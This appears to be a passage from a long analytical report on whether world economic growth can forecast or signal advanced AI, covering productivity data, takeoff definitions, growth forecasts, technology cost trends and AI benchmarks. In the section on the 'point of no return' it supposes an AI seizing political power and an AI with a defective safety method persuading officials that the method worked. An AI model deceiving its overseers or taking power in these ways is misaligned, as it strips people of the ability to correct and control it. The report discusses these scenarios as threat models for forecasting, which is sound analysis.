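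For gross world product, this correction only changes where the output is counted, because a chip that America imports from Taiwan is part of Taiwan's GDP. The construction boom therefore raises GWP by more than it raises American GDP, unless it takes workers and materials away from other projects.

The effect of using AI is much harder to find. US labour productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). But the faster growth began three years before ChatGPT, and better tools of any kind raise output per hour. In the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster used a statistical model to estimate the probability that the United States had entered a period of high productivity growth. Using data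 up to the end of 2025, they estimated 57% for labour productivity but only 21% for TFP.

They infer that workers have more equipment, but that the economy is not yet using its resources much more efficiently. The two measures also diverged in the mid-1990s, before the computer boom was clear, and the same model would have given an uncertain result in 1997. This is a reason not to rule out a larger effect later, but one earlier boom isn't enough to tell how often such signals are false.

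Comparisons between industries also show a small effect of AI on productivity growth so far. The Kansas City Fed found in February 2026 that productivity grew faster in industries that used more AI, but that AI adoption explained only a small share of the overall pickup. Soto and his co-authors found higher productivity growth in the industries most exposed to AI, such as finance and information, but the trends had been fairly consistent over time, so productivity in those industries may already have been growing faster.

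Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, find a larger effect. They attribute half of the 2% annual growth in US labour productivity between 2017 and 2024 to software and software research, and conclude that AI is already materially affecting official figures. However, this category covers much more than generative AI, which hardly any firms used for most of that period.

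Limited use of AI probably explains much of its weak signal in output figures. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, based on a US Census Bureau survey, reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Of those firms, 57% used it in three functions or fewer.

Forecasts of how much AI will eventually raise productivity growth vary about tenfold. Anthropic estimated in November 2025 that current AI models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth, then lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.2 in early 2026, according to the bank BMO. Most private-sector economists expect 0.1 to 0.3 points. BMO notes that Anthropic has a commercial interest in a high estimate.

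Even a clear productivity gain in the United States would be hard to see in GWP, because the country produces about a seventh of world output at purchasing power parity. If AI had caused the entire 0.7-point rise in US productivity growth since 2019, which is very unlikely, it would have added about 0.1 points to world growth. That would shorten a 23-year doubling time by less than a year.

### Could better measurement remove the slowdown?

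Syverson and, separately, David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf examined whether US productivity growth only appears to have slowed because official figures miss so much. According to Korinek and McKelvey, both studies found that mismeasurement is real but too small to explain the slowdown, and that it doesn't match the pattern of slowdowns across countries.

A constant error in measured growth can't explain a change in growth. US labour productivity growth fell by 1.8 percentage points between the computer boom and the years after 2004. If the statistics missed one point of growth in both periods, the true rate fell from 4.3% to 2.5%, which is the same fall. To account for the whole slowdown, annual unmeasured growth would have to have risen by 1.8 points, about 16 times the highest estimate for Facebook.

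The error has probably grown over the much longer record, because new goods appeared far less often before 1800. Correcting it would steepen the acceleration up to the twentieth century, as De Long's adjustment did, but would leave most of the slowdown since the 1960s.

Korinek and McKelvey accept that mismeasuring AI does not yet change headline growth much. They estimate that US AI production in 2025 was worth $250 billion after subtracting inputs such as electricity, which is less than 1% of GDP. As an upper bound, they calculate that AI would have added four percentage points to US growth that year if every quality improvement had passed directly into final goods.

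They expect the problem could become much larger because AI may replace human work, whereas semiconductors and the internet mostly made people more productive. (Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute.) The spending-share calculation suggests that this distinction matters. The Tribune reports that labour received 53% of US business output in the third quarter of 2026. A technology that halved the cost of everything workers do would therefore raise output by about 44%. Spread over ten years, that would add 3.7 percentage points to annual growth, more than enough to show up even in fairly poor statistics.

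## Using growth rates to date advanced AI

Several AI forecasters define advanced AI by its effect on world economic growth. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, called AI transformative if it would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now, or 20% to 30% a year. According to Davidson, she estimated in a draft report that such AI had about a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and about an 80% chance by 2100.

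Her definition assumes that people use the software wherever it would be profitable, a condition Kokotajlo quotes in full in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. AI could therefore count as transformative while statisticians still record growth of 3%. If businesses take ten years to adopt the software, the growth will come ten years after the software arrives.

Paul Christiano used economic growth to describe takeoff speed, AI researchers' term for how suddenly AI would change the world. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, quotes his definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.

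| Doubling time of output | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 3.8 years (Cotra's lower threshold) | 20% |
| 2.6 years (Cotra's upper threshold) | 30% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Even a slow takeoff would be very fast by historical standards. Suppose growth has been 3% for decades and then runs at 6%, 12%, 25%, 50% and 100% in successive years. Output more than doubles in the four years before the final year, so the takeoff is slow. If growth instead stays at 3% until the year before the final year, when it reaches 30%, output rises by only 42% in those four years and the takeoff is fast. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier used "slow" only for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries.

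Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought very powerful AI would come before incredibly powerful AI. He thought the weaker systems might produce growth of 50%, probably some years before the stronger ones produced 100%. He also considered output a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military ones.

### Turning the output curve into a date

If transformative AI is defined by economic growth of 20% to 30% a year, a forecaster can date it by finding when an extrapolated output curve reaches that rate. Davidson read Roodman's model as giving a 50% chance that annual growth would reach 30% by 2043. Kokotajlo started from the model's median date for infinite output, 2047, and calculated a median of 2037 for transformative AI.

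The growth formula for the smooth curve shows how such dates arise. Growth of 20% a year is a continuous rate of ln 1.2, or 0.182. With a scale effect *B* of 0.55, the curve reaches that rate

1 / (0.55 × 0.182) = 10 years

before infinity, which is 2037. The same calculation for 30% growth gives 2040. Davidson's date is probably later because it is a median across futures with random shocks.

To treat these dates for faster growth as dates for advanced AI, a forecaster must assume that output will return to a curve it has been falling behind for decades, that AI will cause the acceleration, and that the acceleration will follow soon after AI arrives.

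The second assumption is the crucial one. Kokotajlo finds it plausible because he doubts that space mining, fusion power or 3D printing could speed up the world economy in the next twenty years or so. But if AI has to come first, its arrival determines when growth accelerates, and the growth record is of little use for predicting when AI will arrive. He compares the method to extrapolating global temperatures to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn.

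Davidson similarly objects that Roodman's curve could show how growth behaves once AI has restored the feedback loop that the demographic transition broke, but not when AI will restore it.

The model also overstates current growth, which makes its predicted dates earlier. Davidson compared its median prediction of 7% for 2020 with growth of about 2% in the leading economies. With *B* at 0.55, growth takes 65 years to rise from 2% to 7% but only another 18 to reach 24%, so starting at 7% instead of 2% removes 65 of the 83 years.

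When Davidson made the model start from growth of 3.5%, the world average over the previous twenty years, the median date for 30% growth moved from 2043 to about 2075. Starting from 2% moved it to 2110 or later. He doesn't claim the adjusted versions are better, since recent growth may have been unusually slow. But if a forecaster trusts the historical acceleration and also accepts today's growth rate, the record alone gives no reason to expect explosive growth by the 2040s.

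Slow growth is not strong evidence against advanced AI either. People had told Kokotajlo that anyone who gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2032 should give nearly the same chance to 8% world growth by 2025. Growth in 2025 was about 3.5%, but that counts against transformative AI by 2032 only if AI would affect output at least seven years before it became transformative.

### Events that could come before the growth

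Kokotajlo is more concerned with the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. AI might cause both this and faster growth, but through different capabilities and after different delays. He argues that anyone who expects the two to coincide needs to explain why.

Advanced AI might shift political power before it speeds up economic growth, partly because of cost. Replacing workers across the economy requires AI that is cheaper than the workers. A system that costs a million dollars a day to run would be useless for that, but a political faction might still pay for its advice. Speeding up the economy also requires designing products and building factories, which takes years. Seizing power can be faster, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

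An AI built with a defective safety method might not have to seize power. It might only need to persuade officials that the method had worked, and Kokotajlo expects that many respected people would already be saying so. In another of his scenarios, rival superpowers keep their best AI secret, so it never reaches the market. In yet another, AI persuasion tools damage public debate so badly that people can no longer agree on how to respond.

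Kokotajlo claims only that the point of no return is loosely connected to faster growth, and these scenarios support that reasonably well. They are not evidence that the point of no return will come first, and he accepts that it could also coincide with faster growth or come years later.

Christiano had described a slow takeoff as resembling the industrial revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. Kokotajlo points out that by 1700, when world output still seemed to be on its old trend, European powers already ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. They also controlled ports along the coasts of Africa and Asia. He thinks that by then it was already much harder for anyone else to change the outcome than in 1500.

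A commenter replied that Kokotajlo was looking at the wrong economy. In the Maddison data, Britain's population rose from 3.9 million in 1500 to 8.6 million in 1700, a doubling time of about 175 years, compared with about 380 years in the usual figures for the world. Someone watching the leading countries could have noticed the change earlier. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than GWP, and that the example supported his argument less than he had thought.

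The same data partly support him, though. Spain's population grew from 6.8 million to 8.8 million over those two centuries, more slowly than the world's, even though it had conquered an empire. Watching the leading countries helps only if the fastest-growing country is also gaining power.

For AI, growth in leading countries could still give a much earlier signal than world growth. The United States produces about a seventh of world output. If AI raised growth there from 2% to 30% and had no effect elsewhere, world growth would initially rise by only four percentage points, to about 7%.

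Another objection to Kokotajlo is that AI can be economically useful in far more ways than it can be disastrous, so growth should accelerate somewhat before any disaster. He answers that a noticeable acceleration might require AI to take over 30% of human tasks, and that by then it could probably cause a point of no return. His answer depends on which tasks AI takes over first. If the first 30% were mostly routine office work, output could accelerate well before AI could cause a point of no return.

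### Gradual progress and sudden growth

Even steady progress in AI could produce a sudden jump in output. The LessWrong post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a scenario in which AI starts as a small part of the economy but grows much faster than the rest. AI hardly affects total output until it is nearly as large as the rest of the economy, and by then a one-year doubling of output may be close.

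In a reply to the post, a commenter assumed that AI substitutes perfectly for people, so total output is AI output plus human output, and that AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling then begins when AI output equals human output, because total output goes from 1 + 1 to 1 + 3. Four years earlier, AI output was close to zero and total output was about half as large. If human output also grows a little, total output doubles over those four years, before the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff is slow.

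The result changes if AI grows faster. The table applies the same reasoning to other growth rates and keeps human output constant.

| AI output multiplies each year by | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins (human output = 1) | Growth of total output over the previous four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 2.9-fold |
| 3 | 1 | 2.0-fold |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.3-fold |
| 10 | 0.125 | 1.1-fold |

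If AI services more than roughly triple each year, the takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition, however smoothly the technology improves. Korinek and McKelvey's spending figures imply that US AI services grew between 3.5-fold and almost 40-fold in 2025, depending on how far prices fell. Both rates are above the threshold, but today's AI services are far from a perfect substitute for people, and the relevant growth rate is the one in the last few years before the doubling.

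Kokotajlo gives two examples of how output could mislead people about takeoff speed. In the first, companies take years to deploy new AI, and research speeds up in the meantime. Everyone has long been alarmed about AI by the time growth jumps from 3% to 300% without stopping at 30%. In the second, a government suddenly builds human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The system soon gets the political outcomes it wants but is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. Under Christiano's definition, the first takeoff is fast and the second is slow. Kokotajlo would reverse these labels, because he cares about how much warning people get before the point of no return.

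Other measures track the technology more directly. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily perform 20% of the world's cognitive tasks and AI that could perform all of them. He gives about a 50% chance that this takes less than three years and about 80% that it takes less than ten. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra now prefers to ask how fast physical technology would advance if AI automated the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. Specifically, she asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year. She still considers GWP important but thinks it adds complications her argument doesn't need.

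These measures fit the question better but are harder to apply, because someone has to judge what share of tasks AI could do, or how many old years of progress a new battery represents. By contrast, statistical offices already publish output figures, and nobody needs access to a company's models to check them. A company can train a model to do well on a particular test, but it can't easily fake a fifth more goods and services worldwide. GWP also covers every industry, so forecasters don't have to decide in advance which jobs matter. The half-point difference between IMF and World Bank growth figures hardly matters when the threshold is 20%.

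Output therefore works well for settling a bet about AI but poorly as an early warning. Kokotajlo considers the stock market value of leading AI companies a significantly better warning sign, since investors can respond to expected profits before anyone earns them.

### Current forecasts of very fast growth

Liu and McKibbin (2025) surveyed long-term projections and found that economists generally agree that growth in world GDP per person will keep slowing in the coming decades because of ageing populations, slower technological progress, weaker investment and stagnating education.

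Forecasters on the website Metaculus expect somewhat more. In June 2026, their estimate for the question *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030?* was 4.4%, up from 3.8% the previous November, though only 36 people had answered. Roodman's curve, which reaches infinity in 2047, implies almost 11% for 2030.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked about growth in the United States instead of the world. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. Respondents predicted average annual growth over five-year periods, first taking everything into account and then assuming rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply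 and reliably as people do. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average.

| Group | Growth in 2045–2049, median | Same, if AI progress is rapid | Chance of growth above 10% | Same, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1% | 5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 1% | 10% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | under 1% | 6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 1% | 7% |

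Even the AI experts' median for rapid progress is far below Cotra's threshold. On Roodman's median path, output would already be infinite by then.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that a separate expert panel gave similar answers for the rest of the world in June and July 2026. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects growth in 2050 of 5% in advanced economies and about 6% in emerging and developing ones. At those rates, world output would double every 12 to 14 years. The median expert also gave a one-in-ten chance of at least 10% growth in advanced economies and at least 11% in the others.

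Prediction platforms give much higher probabilities. Their questions usually require output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so a rebound from a slump doesn't count. The table compares the platforms' forecasts with the dates from Roodman's model.

| Forecast | Deadline | Chance of a year of 30% world growth by then |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman's model, as Davidson reads it | 2043 | 50% |
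| The same model, started from 3.5% growth | about 2075 | 50% |
| Manifold, mid-2025 | before 2035 | 25% |
| Manifold, mid-2025 | before 2043 | 45% |
| Metaculus, date of the first such year, October 2025 | 2055 | 50% |
| Metaculus, highest growth this century, November 2025 | 2100 | about 25% |

Forecasts from two Manifold markets, *Will the world economy grow by more than 30% in a single year before 2043?* and its counterpart for 2035, are close to those of Roodman's unadjusted model. But the markets use play money and had only a few dozen traders.

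The two Metaculus forecasts contradict each other. The 114 people who forecast the first year of 30% growth gave even odds that it would come by 2055. The 51 who forecast the century's highest growth rate (on a question listed beside Barnett's (2020) question about 2030) gave a median of 11.2% and only about a one-in-four chance of 30% or more by 2100. Metaculus estimates have also moved in opposite directions. Between October 2024 and October 2025, the chance of a four-year doubling before 2050 rose from 34% to 43%, while the median date for 30% growth moved later, from 2051 to 2055. Small groups answering separate questions can easily produce such inconsistencies, so all of these numbers are rough.

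The groups differ most in what they expect after AI becomes very capable. On Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), 174 forecasters gave a 58% chance of at least 30% growth in some year within 15 years of human-level AI. Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021) is about the gap between artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities, and the first year of 25% growth. In October 2025 the median forecast for that year was 3.4 years after AGI, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 1.6 years before AGI to 13.7 years after it.

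The economists gave a much lower chance of even 10% growth under rapid AI progress. One question concerns a single year for the world and the other a five-year average for the United States, but that difference can hardly explain so large a gap. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they had different beliefs about the economic effects of capable AI, rather than about how soon it would arrive.

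The economists' reasons included slow adoption, ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Some also told the Forecasting Research Institute that no developed economy had ever sustained double-digit growth. Under Cotra's definition, slow adoption would delay the growth but would not stop the AI from counting as transformative, whereas a lasting energy shortage could. Someone who expects AI to outperform people at most tasks by 2030 could therefore expect transformative AI much later, or never.

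## What a growth trend can say about a specific capability

Forecasters can't predict when AI will gain a particular ability, such as proving new theorems or finishing a week of programming unaided, from the growth rate of the world economy alone. This is true even if they know that rate exactly for decades ahead, because many different combinations of technologies can produce the same total output.

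### One growth rate, many combinations

Over a single year, output growth is approximately a weighted sum:

output growth = *w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*g*ₙ

where each *g* is the growth of one sector and each *w* is that sector's share of spending. Suppose an economy spends 70% on services, 25% on food and manufactured goods, and 5% on computing. All four economies in the table grow by 3%.

| Economy | Services (70%) | Goods (25%) | Computing (5%) | Total growth |
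|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even growth | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Computing boom | 2% | 2% | 22% | 3% |
| Services boom | 4% | 0.8% | 0% | 3% |
| Manufacturing boom | 1% | 8% | 6% | 3% |

At these rates, computing output doubles in three and a half years during the computing boom and never doubles during the services boom. Someone who sees only the total can't tell which boom is happening. The formula is one equation with three unknowns, so almost any growth rates for services and goods are possible if computing makes up the difference. With a thousand technologies, a forecaster could choose 999 of the growth rates freely.

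A computing boom might not show up in gross world product even later, because goods that get cheaper usually take a smaller share of spending. A capability is also much narrower than a sector. Before AI could write usable programs, nobody paid for its programs, so this ability had zero weight in gross world product. AI could improve from hopeless to nearly useful at programming without adding anything to output through sales of its programs.

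Records of what individual technologies cost show that they don't tend to advance together. Fast GWP growth therefore doesn't imply fast progress in most fields, so GWP can't serve as a guide to a specific capability on that basis.

### How differently technologies improve

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares three sources of electricity. The price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. Nuclear power became two or three times as expensive after the first commercial plants opened in the 1950s. Solar modules cost about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars, a 2,330-fold fall. World output grew roughly eightfold between those two dates. A forecaster in 1956 who knew this growth in advance could not have worked out from it which of the three would become cheap.

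Farmer and Lafond collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from milk and beer to computer memory. For 53 of them, the fall in costs was statistically significant at the 10% level. The table converts some of their estimates into annual percentages and halving times.

| Technology | Average fall in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 10 months |
| Hard disk drives | 44% | 14 months |
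| Transistors | 39% | 17 months |
| Solar modules | 10% | 7 years |
| Cars (US) | 8% | 9 years |
| Benzene | 5% | 14 years |
| Milk (US) | 2% | 35 years |

The cost of DNA sequencing halved about forty times as fast as the cost of milk. Some of the spread in these rates could arise because the data series cover different years. Many of the chemical series, for example, come from a 1972 book. But average world growth has stayed between 3% and 5% in every decade since 1950, so differences in growth between periods can explain very little of a fortyfold gap.

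The data have other weaknesses. Farmer and Lafond used whatever series they could find, and more than half are for chemicals. They also had to treat an old television and a much better new one as the same product, which understates progress. Correcting for quality would probably widen the spread, because a kilogram of benzene has changed much less than a television.

### Forecasting a technology from its own past

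A forecaster can avoid the problem of the total by extrapolating the technology's own trend. Farmer and Lafond tested how well this works with a simple model:

ln(cost next year) = ln(cost this year) + average yearly change + random shock

They pretended to be at a date in the past, estimated the average yearly change in costs from the previous five changes, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. They repeated this for every possible starting date, which gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened.

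If the shocks are independent, the average squared error should grow in proportion to

*τ* + *τ*²/*m*

where *τ* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term is there because shocks accumulate. The second is there because a forecaster who has misjudged the trend gets further from the truth every year. With five yearly changes, the typical error of a 20-year forecast is about nine times that of a one-year forecast. With sixteen, it is six or seven times as large.

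Actual errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts. But the average squared error was about twice what independent shocks would produce, because a year of unusually fast or slow progress tended to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond adjusted the model for this and used it to forecast solar prices from 2013. They expected the 10% annual decline to continue, which implies about 15 cents per watt in 2030. They also gave about a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

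These uncertainties look larger when we turn them into dates. One standard deviation in their forecast for 2030 is a factor of 2.8 in price, which is ten years of progress if prices fall 10% a year. A forecaster could be fairly confident that solar modules will get cheaper and still be wrong by a decade about when a module will cost 15 cents. Farmer and Lafond found that the progress of faster-improving technologies also varies more from year to year, so those technologies aren't necessarily easier to date.

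Béla Nagy and his co-authors (2013) had already used a very similar set of technologies to compare several forecasting formulas. A general version of Moore's law, in which costs fall by a constant percentage each year, roughly tied for best with Wright's law, in which costs fall by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. According to a summary in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), the square root of the logarithmic error grew linearly with the forecasting horizon, by about 2.5% a year. The logarithmic error itself therefore quadruples when the horizon doubles, whereas the typical error in Farmer and Lafond's formula at most doubles. Farmer and Lafond argue that their model is better because it lets shocks permanently change the cost, while Nagy's group assumed that costs return to the old trend line.

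Wright's law forecasts from the amount produced, which is an economic quantity, so its accuracy is some evidence of how much economic data can add to a forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that it forecasts only slightly better than Moore's law, and that the two usually miss in the same direction by similar amounts. This is expected, since the two laws make the same prediction whenever production grows at a steady percentage rate. If production of solar modules adds little to a forecast of their price, gross world product is unlikely to add more.

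All these studies forecast the cost of products that people could already buy. A capability that nobody has achieved yet has no price history, and it may arrive suddenly.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* looked for sudden jumps in past technologies to get a baseline for AI, which researchers could then adjust using evidence about AI itself. It measured each jump by how many years the previous trend would have needed to make the same progress. For example, if the record bridge length had been growing by one metre a year, a new bridge 150 metres longer than any before it would be a jump of 150 years.

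*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) covers 37 trends and reports ten events that clearly and abruptly contributed more progress than another century of the previous trend would have. Another five contributed between ten and a hundred years' worth. *A prior for technological discontinuities* cites AI Impacts' figures, in which 32% of the trends had at least one of the larger jumps. It also reports a separate, less strict count that found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies (24%).

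These shares may be too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts was searching for jumps and people tend to remember dramatic cases. The size of a jump also depends on which measure the researcher chooses. For example, an aircraft might break the speed record by a huge margin and still carry passengers at the usual cost per mile.

Jumps have been far more common in individual technologies than in world output, which has shifted to a much faster growth rate only twice in Hanson's account. Most of the technologies that jumped must have been too small a part of the economy, or too slow to spread, to change its growth rate much. Smooth GWP growth is therefore weak evidence that AI capabilities will improve smoothly.

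### AI benchmarks and world output since 2023

Recent AI progress can be compared directly with a growth trend. METR, a research group in Berkeley, measures how well AI systems complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It times human experts on each task, then fits a curve for each AI system that relates the chance of success to the experts' time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve gives an even chance of success. The horizon measures difficulty by human working time, so a system with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much faster than a human expert.

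FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems maintained by Epoch AI, and Tier 4 contains the hardest. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) gives the best Tier 4 scores at launch and in September 2026. The growth of world output in the table is an estimate from IMF figures. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) gives 3.3% for 2024, and Business Standard reports 3.5% for 2025 and a forecast of 3.1% for 2026. The estimate assumes the 2024 rate for the last nine months of 2023.

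| Measure | Earlier result | Later result | Growth of world output in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, released March 2023) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated March 2026) | About 10% |
| Best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | About 4% |

The time horizon grew at least 270-fold, about eight doublings, or one every four and a half months. GWP grew by about a seventh of a doubling over the same period. During the FrontierMath period, GWP growth slowed slightly while AI went from solving two or three problems to solving nearly all of them. A forecaster who knew GWP perfectly up to 2026 would still have had no reason to expect either result.

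Both comparisons have measurement problems, though none is large enough to reverse the conclusion. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised recent time horizons by up to a quarter. That is a third of a doubling, or about six weeks of progress at the recent pace. A bigger problem is that the test has too few tasks that the best models can't do. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable for this reason. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, a difference of well over a year of progress.

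The same proportional increase in time horizon can be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that took people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. About three of the eight doublings since GPT-4 fall in the easier range.

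Epoch AI corrected its problem set in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The first score is for the original 50 Tier 4 problems and the second is for a corrected set of 43. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the early score on the answerable ones would have been about 10% instead of 5%. Most of the improvement is therefore real progress on these problems. But scores can't exceed 100%, so this benchmark can no longer measure whether AI is still improving at mathematics.

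METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results from them. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, so 16 hours is unlikely to remain the highest reliable figure for long.

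### What benchmarks add, and what they leave out

A benchmark defines the task in advance and gives a result soon after a model exists. METR typically needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, including checking the results. The same model would affect world output only after businesses had adopted it, which can take years.

A direct trend can still give the wrong date. The original time-horizon paper estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, at about 110 minutes. At that pace, a 16-hour horizon would have arrived around February 2027. Claude Mythos Preview had reached it by March 2026, almost a year earlier. The paper had noted that the trend might have sped up since 2024. An error of a year is small compared with the differences between extrapolations of world output, whose dates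 can vary by decades depending on how the forecaster matches the curve to recent growth.

Benchmarks can also quickly reveal a change of pace. In November 2026, METR published an independent assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A comparable change in the pace of one company's research would be invisible in GWP.

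However, a benchmark score doesn't measure economic value. METR lists several reasons why an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do every job in eight-hour stretches:

- Its tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, while much real work does not.
- The human times are for skilled people who are new to the project, and someone who already knows the project would often be faster.
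- Horizons vary greatly between kinds of work, and AI does noticeably worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that, because of these problems, the benchmark tells us almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace many office workers. He adds that the human times come from a very small and unrepresentative group. METR's results on open-ended tasks support part of his criticism. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

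Records of how companies use AI give a more realistic measure. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares horizons from benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than benchmark trends predicted. If he is right, extrapolating the benchmark overstates both what AI can do at work and how fast that is improving. But the companies' tasks were not a controlled test, and employees may give harder work to better models, which would hide some of the progress.

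METR has also tried measuring AI research in dollars. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI system and a human researcher make the same improvement to a project. AI is cheaper only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500, for each 1% improvement in speed. METR allowed each AI model up to $10,000, enough for people to gain about 4%. The two best models gained 1% and 1.5%, and the estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. An expenditure horizon comes closer to measuring economic value than a time horizon does, but this trial covers only one unusual project, and METR considers the human cost very uncertain.

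Outsiders also cannot always check direct evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Some of the remaining evidence is hard to interpret. Employees who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, yet the index was rising only about twice as fast as before. The employees may have overestimated the benefit, or their work may have sped up while other parts of the research, such as waiting for experiments, did not.

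### What the growth record can contribute

Output data are still useful for questions about the economy as a whole. Because growth has changed pace sharply before, a forecaster should give some probability to another such change, even without knowing which technology would cause it. For a jump in a single measure of AI, AI Impacts' figure of about one trend in three is a more relevant base rate than the two changes in world growth. Since most jumps in a technology have not transformed world growth, a sudden rise in a benchmark score is, by itself, weak evidence that growth is about to increase tenfold.

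GWP also limits how much the world can spend on any one technology. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reports that these four companies planned to raise their capital spending by 77% in a year. Companies buy chips and buildings at market prices, so the right comparison is world output in current dollars at market exchange rates, not the PPP totals used for long-run growth. Taking that output to be about $120 trillion, a round figure, gives

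$725 billion / $120 trillion = 0.6%

If spending keeps growing by 77% a year and world output in current dollars grows by 5%, the share reaches 5% after

ln(5 / 0.6) / ln(1.77 / 1.05) = 4.1 years

or around 2030. The size of world output hardly affects this. Using $110 trillion or $130 trillion changes the answer by about two months.

| Year | Spending by the four companies | Share of world output |
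|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 0.6% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 1.7% |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 4.9% |
| 2032 | $22 trillion | 14% |
| 2034 | $70 trillion | 39% |
| 2036 | $219 trillion | 112% |

The last row is impossible, so spending growth must slow before then, and probably much earlier. If the world invests about a quarter of its output, a 5% share would take a fifth of all investment, and investors would have to give up many houses, roads and factories to pay for it. The figures are only a rough guide to AI spending, because the four companies also build things such as warehouses, and other companies and governments also build data centres.

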